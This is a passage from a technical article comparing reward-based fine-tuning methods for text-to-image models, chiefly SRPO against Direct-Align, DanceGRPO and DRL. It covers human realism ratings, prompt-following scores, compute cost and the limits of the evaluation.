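| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 0.289 |

All four methods that optimized the ordinary score raised it. Three of them made the images less realistic than the untuned model's, and DRaFT-LV left realism about the same. SRPO raised the "excellent" rate for realism from 8.2 to 38.9 percent without changing the average HPSv2.1 score. *Step Back to Move Forward* describes a milder case, in which its method scored slightly below DanceGRPO on the rewards but won 69 percent of the human comparisons of image quality.

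Direct-Align and SRPO share most of their optimizer, so the rise in the table from 5.9 percent with Direct-Align to 38.9 percent with SRPO must come mainly from how SRPO uses the reward. SRPO also matched prompts almost as well as the untuned model, with a GenEval score of 0.665 compared with 0.678. DanceGRPO's score fell to 0.585.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Annotators were instructed to lower the realism rating for oily surfaces, over-saturated colours, abnormal highlights and overly simple textures. These are legitimate faults, but tuning on HPSv2.1 tends to produce them, so the scale was especially sensitive to the faults SRPO corrects. Annotators also judged each image relative to the others. Untuned FLUX might have received more "excellent" ratings if its images had not been shown beside SRPO's.

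The small differences in the table are less certain than the large one. Each method received about 2,500 ratings, but the five ratings for each prompt aren't independent. ReFL's drop from 8.2 to 5.5 percent could partly reflect the choice of prompts, but SRPO's gain is far too large to be explained that way.

Realism also meant something different in this evaluation, where annotators judged whether an image looked real and free of artifacts. DRL measures closeness to a stated set of reference images. Photographs were only one of the four prompt categories, so a more photographic image wasn't necessarily closer to a suitable reference set.

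### Words or reference images

SRPO needs much less compute. It used about 5.3 GPU-hours on Nvidia H20 chips, compared with about 190 on H200 chips for one DRL run on SiT, although the generators and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison. SRPO also lets a developer ask for a brighter image or a comic style by changing a few words.

That control depends on what the reward model learned from its labels. SRPO worked best with "painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training prompts. "Cyberpunk" was rarer, and tuning on it produced grid-like artifacts. When Shen, Li and colleagues replaced the preference model with an ordinary CLIP model, realism improved only a little, so SRPO still benefits from preference labels. Without preference labels, SRPO has no reward model to correct, and the discriminator is the only option left.

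The two approaches can also be combined. Shen, Li and colleagues applied SRPO to real photographs instead of the generator's own images and report another significant gain in realism, which they support with sample pictures. A developer could run DRL first and then use SRPO's contrasted score in the second stage. Comparing that combination with each method alone, on the same generator and with human raters, would show whether the discriminator still helps when the preference reward is less biased.
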